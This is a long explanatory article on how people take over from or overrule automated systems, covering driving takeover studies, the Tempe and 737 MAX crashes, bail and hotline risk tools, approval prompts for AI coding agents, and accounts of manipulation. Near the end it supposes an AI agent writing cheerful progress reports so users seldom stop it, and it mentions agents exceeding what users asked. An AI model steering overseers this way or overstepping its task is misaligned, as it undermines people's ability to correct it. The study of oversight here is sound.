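*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the car's request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest was in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have more time use more of it, for example to check their mirrors, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean the driver couldn't have responded sooner.

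Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the effects of different factors on takeover time. Its baseline is an urgent case in which the car sounds an alarm, the driver has been looking at a screen she isn't holding, and she doesn't have to allow for other traffic. Each other row changes one feature of this case. The distances assume the car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h).

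| Situation | Takeover time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 65 m |
| The car also alerts her by vibration | 1.80 s | 54 m |
| She wasn't doing a visual task | 1.95 s | 59 m |
| She must allow for other traffic | 2.58 s | 77 m |
| There is no alarm sound | 2.66 s | 80 m |
| She is holding a device | 2.71 s | 81 m |
| The situation isn't urgent | 3.43 s | 103 m |

The effects multiply, so a driver holding a phone in traffic, with no alarm sound, would need about 4.0 seconds to take over, in which time the car would travel about 121 metres. Age made no consistent difference.

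The car also needs room to stop once she has reacted. If $v$ is its speed, $t$ the takeover time and $a$ the braking rate, the total distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres per second, a car travels 90 metres during a three-second takeover. Braking hard at 7.5 metres per second squared takes another 60 metres, so the driver needs 150 metres of clear road to stop.

The average takeover times probably understate how long drivers would need in a first emergency. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Researchers also left out drivers who never reacted. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe warning time because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, including those who have fallen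 asleep.

### Reacting is not the same as regaining control

Takeover time usually ends when the driver first uses the controls, so it doesn't measure how well they drive afterwards. In some of the experiments, drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or swerved dangerously. Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. At 30 metres a second, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

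Even a driver who reacts quickly may not be able to prevent a crash. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 in China was approaching roadworks at 116 km/h with driver assistance on. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, and three people died. The driver reacted faster than the average in the experiments, but had almost no time to understand the road ahead or decide what to do.

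### The ironies of automation

Much of this problem arose in factories and aircraft before it arose in driving. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators to do the rest. Operators then have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running, but the automation has deprived them of practice. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or her own correction was too large.

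An operator who takes over from automation in an emergency also doesn't know what the plant has been doing recently. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but she has no chance to do that.

Telling operators to pay closer attention doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

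Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and varied how much of the task the program did. When the program failed, people who had left the whole task to it took longer to decide. They could still perceive the relevant facts but were worse at working out what those facts meant. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced the problem. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the change from working on the task to watching it.

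Their result concerns awareness of the current situation, which people can lose within one session. Manual skill may fade over a longer period.

### Does skill fade?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software.

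The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the study didn't randomise patients between the two periods. The total number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors might have found less even if they had never used the software. The average number of advanced adenomas (the kind more likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed.

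A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

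Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the loss disappears once people stop using the software, they may have become less attentive without forgetting how to do the work. The loss would still matter when a person has to take over, because they have been relying on the machine until that moment.

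### Tempe: the alert came too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

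| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detect Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | The software keeps changing its classification of her and fails to predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency, but delays its response for a second in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 s | The car starts to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the wheel |

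Fortune (2019) reported that the software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The takeover failed because the car did not alert the operator in time. Even if it had sounded an alarm as soon as it recognised the emergency, the operator would have had only 1.2 seconds to respond, less than half the average takeover time in the experiments. An alarm at the first detection would have left 2.9 seconds after an average takeover, about enough to stop from the car's speed of roughly 70 km/h.

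The operator was also streaming a television programme on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. According to Streetsblog, Uber had no formal safety plan and five months earlier had cut the operators in each car from two to one. A second person might have noticed Herzberg or told the operator to put the phone away.

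### The 737 MAX: alerts without understanding

The pilots were attentive in two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents the sensor's readings were far too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand.

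According to Indonesia's final accident report, the pilots of the Lion Air flight did not understand what their aircraft was doing. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and other warnings showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. None of them identified MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on his control column, but each correction only delayed the next nose-down push. After he handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too small and the aircraft dived.

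Two switches in the cockpit would have cut electric power to the stabiliser motor. A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before, used the switches and landed safely. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit that day, which may have made the fault easier to understand.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly. The NTSB found in 2019 that the company had tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, without reproducing the sensor fault and the alarms that came with it. Its test pilots therefore faced a problem that was easier to understand than the Lion Air crew's.

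The Ethiopian crew got further. They used the cutoff switches, which Boeing had highlighted after the first crash, but then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel extremely hard to turn. When they restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had broadly understood the fault and chosen a suitable action, but couldn't carry it out. The NTSB later argued that Ethiopia's report gave too little weight to the crew's failure to reduce engine power, which had let the speed build up. Even so, Boeing's procedure depended on a control that was hardly usable in those conditions.

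### The moral crumple zone

After accidents like these, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

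Tempe fits this description in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was significantly at fault, since watching the road was her whole job. But Uber had given one person a task that Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as humanly impossible, and had done little to check whether she was doing it. Elish's idea can apply to an operator who is partly at fault, as long as she bears more of the blame than her share of the control justifies.

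Courts can divide the blame differently. In August 2025, a Florida jury held a Tesla driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver, using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. A verdict like this gives manufacturers a financial reason to stop relying on drivers to stay attentive, although it comes years after the crash.

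### Making the machine reach a safe state

A car that can bring itself to a safe state doesn't need the driver to respond in time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If a failure happens too fast for people to respond, she wrote, the response must be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

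United Nations Regulation No. 157 takes this approach for cars that let the driver stop watching the road. When such a car reaches a limit, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If she doesn't respond, it begins to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the signal. At 30 metres a second it travels 300 metres in that time, and another 112 if it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car must therefore be able to drive itself for more than 400 metres after the signal. Such a system is much harder to build than an alarm, which is why manufacturers first offered it only for slow motorway traffic.

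Most current driver-assistance systems still need the driver to supervise them. A separate UN regulation, No. 171, requires cars to monitor whether she is paying attention. Since September 2025 it has also allowed them to start some motorway manoeuvres without her command, so she may have to supervise a lane change she didn't choose. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. A driver can't easily prevent such an error, because she has no reason to intervene until the car has begun to make it.

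Automatic stopping can also go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. During a power cut in the same city in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had failed and blocked traffic. Stopping was reasonable for each car on its own, but many stationary cars can obstruct an ambulance. A machine that chooses its own safe state has to detect correctly what is under and around it, and it may already have failed to do so.

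### Taking over from a software agent

An agent that writes software can usually pause without causing an accident, so the person taking over needs to understand its work more than to react quickly. Suppose an agent gets stuck after spending six hours making 300 changes to a company's payroll program. An engineer who needs two minutes to read each change would need ten hours to catch up, which is longer than the agent worked. She may not have that much time if employees are due to be paid the next morning.

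She could ask the agent for a summary, but if it has misunderstood the task, the summary may repeat the mistake. The company could instead make the agent pause after every 20 changes so that she can review them. She would still spend ten hours reading in total, but she would never be more than 40 minutes behind. Saving a working version at each pause would also let her discard the latest changes and continue from a program she understands.

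She also needs to be able to do the work herself. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The experiment measured what people learned from one short task, not whether experts lose old skills. But an engineer who takes over from a stuck agent has to diagnose errors.

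The same article describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time their employer removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. If the payroll staff have lost their skills in the same way, they can stop the agent and restore yesterday's program, but they can't take over the work. They could keep the ability by running one small department's payroll by hand each month, which would take up some of the time the agent saves.

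## Overriding an AI recommendation

Overriding a system takes less work than taking over from it, because the system keeps doing the task and a reviewer only has to find and replace the wrong outputs. But she may also replace correct outputs, so adding a reviewer can make the results worse.

### When review helps

Suppose a system gets a proportion $e$ of its cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share $c$ of those errors, but also wrongly overrules a share $f$ of the correct outputs. After her review, the error rate is

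$$e(1-c) + f(1-e)$$

This is lower than $e$ only if

$$c\,e > f(1-e)$$

In a hypothetical benefits office, software decides 1,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrules 5% of the correct decisions.

| | 50 wrong decisions | 950 correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| She overrules | 30 | 47.5 |
| She accepts | 20 | 902.5 |

The office now makes 67.5 errors, the 20 she missed and the 47.5 she introduced, while the software alone made 50. She caught most of the software's errors, but it made 19 times as many correct decisions, so wrongly overruling a small share of them added more errors than she removed. To match the software's 50 errors, she would have to catch 95% of its errors or wrongly overrule no more than about 3.2% of its correct decisions.

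The same reviewer would be useful if the software were worse. If it erred in 20% of cases, she would reduce the number of errors from 200 to 120, but if it erred in only 1%, she would increase them from 10 to 53.5. So as a system improves, its reviewer has to become more careful about overruling it.

An office can check the condition without knowing any of the three rates. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. Here only 30 of the 77.5 overrides (39%) are right, and rechecking a sample of overridden claims would probably reveal the problem.

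If some errors do more harm than others, the office should weight them by harm. Suppose the software's errors are wrongful refusals, the reviewer's are payments to people who don't qualify, and a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm. Her 30 corrections then prevent far more harm than her 47.5 mistakes cause, and the office should keep her.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead a person to reject it, lowers $c$. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a pilot relies on the cockpit warnings and stops checking the instruments. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor orders an invasive test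 that the patient's other results don't support.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person using it. This raises $f$. A reviewer with strong algorithm aversion can make a good system much less accurate, whereas one with extreme automation bias never overrides anything and so leaves the error rate unchanged.

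The research De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that people rely more on a system when tasks are complex or time is short, and less after seeing it repeat a mistake. Giving them some control over its output counteracts the drop. The kind of task may matter too. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in cockpits and medical diagnosis, where there is a fact to get right, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, where even the best model is often wrong and its users see it fail.

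Explaining a recommendation may not remedy either problem. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. An explanation that makes every output more persuasive lowers both $f$ and $c$. Green also cites evidence that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

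People's reliance on a system also depends on what they could be blamed for. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that it reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judges, because some of the blame could fall on the tool.

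Some earlier experiments found that accountability reduces automation bias, but public pressure doesn't necessarily improve judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the vote, and the rate of misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. A judge may expect more criticism for releasing someone who commits a crime than for detaining someone who wouldn't have, which would make following a recommendation to detain the safer choice for her.

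### Call screeners with a faulty tool

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how trained staff respond when a tool is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score the risk in each case from 1 to 20. When the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. But the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

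Staff used the tool. They still investigated about 45% of referrals overall, but the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among referrals that a correct score would have labelled mandatory. They also resisted some of the tool's errors, investigating 57% of the cases it labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the cases it labelled mandatory.

That difference is modest, since staff dropped 43% of the mistaken cases and about a third of the labelled cases overall. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose scores had been too low and for only 15% of the rest, which supported the staff's judgement.

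De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test why the staff noticed, but they point to the information available. Staff had heard the call and could look up the county's records, which still showed the correct figures. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who join later may never acquire that skill, or may lose it, and the same fault could mislead them more often.

### Bail judges who overrode a working tool

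Most of the bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool they overrode. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judge made the final decision. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

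The law required these judges to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, so there was a clear standard for their decisions. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which in effect assigned cases to judges at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released everyone below that score. They then compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so a judge who was merely more lenient didn't count as less accurate.

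On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had similar politics and experience to the others, and overrode the tool about as often. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they made better use of information the tool didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants.

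A court might want to let only the better judges override the tool, but Angelova and colleagues' estimates are generally too imprecise to identify them. The researchers suggest teaching judges which additional factors matter, such as a defendant's ability to pay.

The hotline staff seem to have been in a better position than the judges because they had heard the call, while the judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. But the studies also asked different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff responded to a malfunction, and didn't show that staff outperformed a correctly working tool. People may catch an obvious malfunction and still make decisions less accurate when the tool is working properly.

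### People and AI systems in experiments

Laboratory results fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems examined, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 (Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but it did worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

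The combination of person and AI system beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the system to begin with, but did worse than the system alone by 0.54 when the system was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments.

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

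With the bird photographs, the software got 27 in every 100 wrong, while people and software together got only 10 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the software's errors. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, reviewers are least reliable on tasks that people do badly, which are the tasks organisations have most reason to use the software for.

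Newer language models and other generative AI systems haven't changed this result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about such systems, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People and AI systems working together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from the small part of the data that included AI systems working alone. Results were better when people and AI systems handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though they had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis. These associations don't establish causes. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

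The comparison between a human-AI team and the better of the two working alone is decisive only if an organisation could leave the decision to the AI system. If law or ethics requires a human decision, the team's gain over people working alone matters more.

### Does requiring review make things worse?

Governments often allow software to inform serious decisions on condition that an official can overrule it. Green examined 41 such policies and found little evidence that people can do what the policies require. He also argues that the requirement does harm, because it reassures people about tools they might otherwise reject.

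One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it can't change any sentence. If it does change sentences, he argues, the court's worries about its errors still apply, even when judges are told to be careful.

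The requirement also shifts blame onto the reviewer, much as a human operator is blamed after a crash in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green would therefore require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it and to include evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then have to approve the justification.

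Review can work when the reviewer has her own information about the case and the authority to act on it. The hotline study supports this reply to Green, who acknowledges it. Offices can also protect the reviewer's independence. Green mentions promising experiments in which people make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation, which gives them something to compare it with.

This reply limits Green's first claim, but much of his policy still applies. An office would still have to show that its own reviewers resemble the hotline staff more than the bail judges, which is the kind of evidence he wants. His objection to unjust tools doesn't depend on whether reviewers make mistakes. If a city shouldn't be using facial recognition to watch its residents, a reviewer who corrects every false match only makes the practice easier to defend. However, his remedy could fail if agencies write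 their justifications as mechanically as clerks click "approve".

### Approval prompts

Many users of AI agents now review the agents' actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these prompts.

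A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful user would approve just as many prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. A better test is whether people stop the dangerous ones. According to Hyrax, a software company's blog that relays Anthropic's figures, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic used such results to justify "auto mode", which lets Claude work without asking about each command. It made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026.

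The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and a full comparison would also need to count the harmless commands that people and the classifier block. But a needless refusal usually does a programmer little harm, while a deleted database can do a great deal. That makes $c$ much more important than $f$ here, and a reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous commands provides very little protection.

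Reviewers of AI-written code also become more permissive over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some of this shift may be justified, if the agents' code improved or the reviewers learned what the agents do well.

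Approval prompts often give people too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

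*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore ask for approval less often because a tired user kept clicking yes. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action.

Other designs change what the user has to decide.

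| Design | What the user approves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Each action | The user stops reading |
| Always allow | Every future use of a tool | A later use may be dangerous |
| Limited permission | Uses within a boundary, such as emails to colleagues | The boundary may be too wide |
| Plan approval | The plan, before work starts | The agent may depart from it |
| Screening by risk | Only actions that software rates as risky | The software may miss some |

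Some evidence supports limiting permissions and having users approve plans. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. This habit did less harm when the researchers' own tool attached a boundary to every such permission. Plans seem to get more attention than single commands, since Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified screening by risk as the only approach said to offer both high security and little fatigue, but found no product that used it. Anthropic's auto mode now looks like a version of it.

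Asking users to review fewer actions can stop more of the dangerous ones, even if the software that selects actions for review misses many of them. Suppose the software selects a share $s$ of the dangerous actions, and a user who sees few prompts catches 60% of the dangerous actions she reviews. She then stops $0.6s$ of all dangerous actions, which exceeds the 13.6% in Anthropic's test if the software selects at least 23% of them. The 60% is an assumption, but it illustrates how much the user's attention matters. These prompts won't stop an agent that does more than the user asked while staying within its permissions. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do this.

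### Intervening without constant monitoring

People who run many automated processes can't review all of them, and Herrmann (2025) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that they shouldn't have to. He proposes systems that normally run unattended but let people intervene on particular occasions. During an intervention, the system stays active in the background, and it resumes normal operation after a set time or when the situation changes.

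Herrmann's example is a lorry's automatic braking system, which may brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend it briefly, then restore it and tell the driver. Herrmann orders possible interventions by the mental effort they require:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
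|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects an output | Delay an order of goods until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes over briefly or changes one decision | Steer through roadworks |
| 3 | Changes a rule or threshold for the present case | Drive more slowly through attractive scenery |
| 4 | Makes such a change as an experiment | Avoid a road to see whether journeys get faster |
| 5 | Changes how the system will act for a future period | Reduce garden watering for some days |
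| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delay a home's power-hungry appliances until the sun is out |

Systems should also record each intervention. If a bank clerk corrects the same fault in a credit model every day, the bank should change the model, and a record of her overrides would show where the fault lies. Herrmann adds that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's output only if their organisation backs them. The hotline staff had the authority to overrule their tool, whereas a clerk whose manager questions every override has that authority formally but not in practice.

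Herrmann derived his scheme from theory, and he knows of no complete interface of this kind to test. The scheme also requires people to notice when they should step in, which is difficult if they seldom look. Experiments can help them learn when to look. In one of his cases, a plant operator receives a warning that a pump is about to fail. She keeps a spare ready and lets the pump run to find out whether the warning was right. If she does this often enough, she can estimate the system's error rate, which she needs to judge whether her overrides help.

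## When influence on a person becomes covert steering

A plant operator who tests a pump warning learns something from the result only if she judges it for herself. Anyone who decides when to stop or overrule an AI system must likewise judge for themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that psychological manipulation, subliminal persuasion, indoctrination and strong nudging violate Fischer and Ravizza's condition that a decision be the person's own. To the extent that a system steers a person in these ways, that person does not control it.

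Suppose a company trains an AI agent to finish long tasks without interruption, and the agent learns to write cheerful progress reports because users who read them seldom intervene. A user has a working stop button but doesn't press it because the reports reassure her, so the agent has partly caused her decision to let it continue.

Covert steering means influencing a person's beliefs, wants or choices without her knowledge or agreement. Much ordinary influence is not covert steering, because people can see it or have asked for it.

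### From persuasion to coercion

A gym that wants a member to renew could influence her in several ways.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the gym does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives her reasons she can weigh | Shows her that she came 80 times this year |
| Nudging | Arranges her options without removing any or changing what they cost | Puts "renew" at the top of the page |
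| Manipulation | Interferes with how she decides | Sends the offer when its app detects that she feels bad about her body |
| Deception | Gives her a false belief | Says that the price rises tomorrow, when it doesn't |
| Coercion | Leaves her one acceptable option | Threatens to publish her medical notes |

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact, since the victim sees that only one option is acceptable and rationally takes it. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate others with true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend from flying can tell her about real recent crashes.

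The boundary around manipulation is harder to draw. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs may give a smoker no new information without clearly manipulating her. A nudge can be as innocent as a sensible page layout, or it can take advantage of people being tired and in a hurry.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them.

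In other accounts, manipulation bypasses reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage the person's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing so. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he later switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggests laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

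These accounts lead to different answers in three cases. In the first, an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they untick a box on a form that explains this default. In the second, a video app orders clips by how long it predicts each user will watch. In the third, a charity's chatbot says it is an AI system seeking a donation, then makes whichever appeal has raised the most money.

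| Is it manipulative? | Pension default | Video feed | Labelled chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, since staff can see what the box does | Yes, if it exploits weaknesses the user doesn't know it has found | Not in its aim, but perhaps in how it picks its appeals |
| Bypassing reason | Largely, since it works through inertia | Yes, when it holds attention by reflex | Only if the appeal avoids argument, for instance by inducing guilt |
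| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the employer chose it only because people leave boxes alone | Yes, since it selects for watching time | Yes, since it selects for money raised |

Sunstein's version risks counting harmless influence as manipulation. Shouting "duck!" at someone gives her no time to deliberate, but she has an excellent reason to duck. The word "sufficiently" also assumes an answer to the moral question of how much reflection people owe one another.

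Klenk objects to the hidden-influence account with cases of open manipulation. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. His tactic is obvious, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also cite guilt trips, and conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but does not define it.

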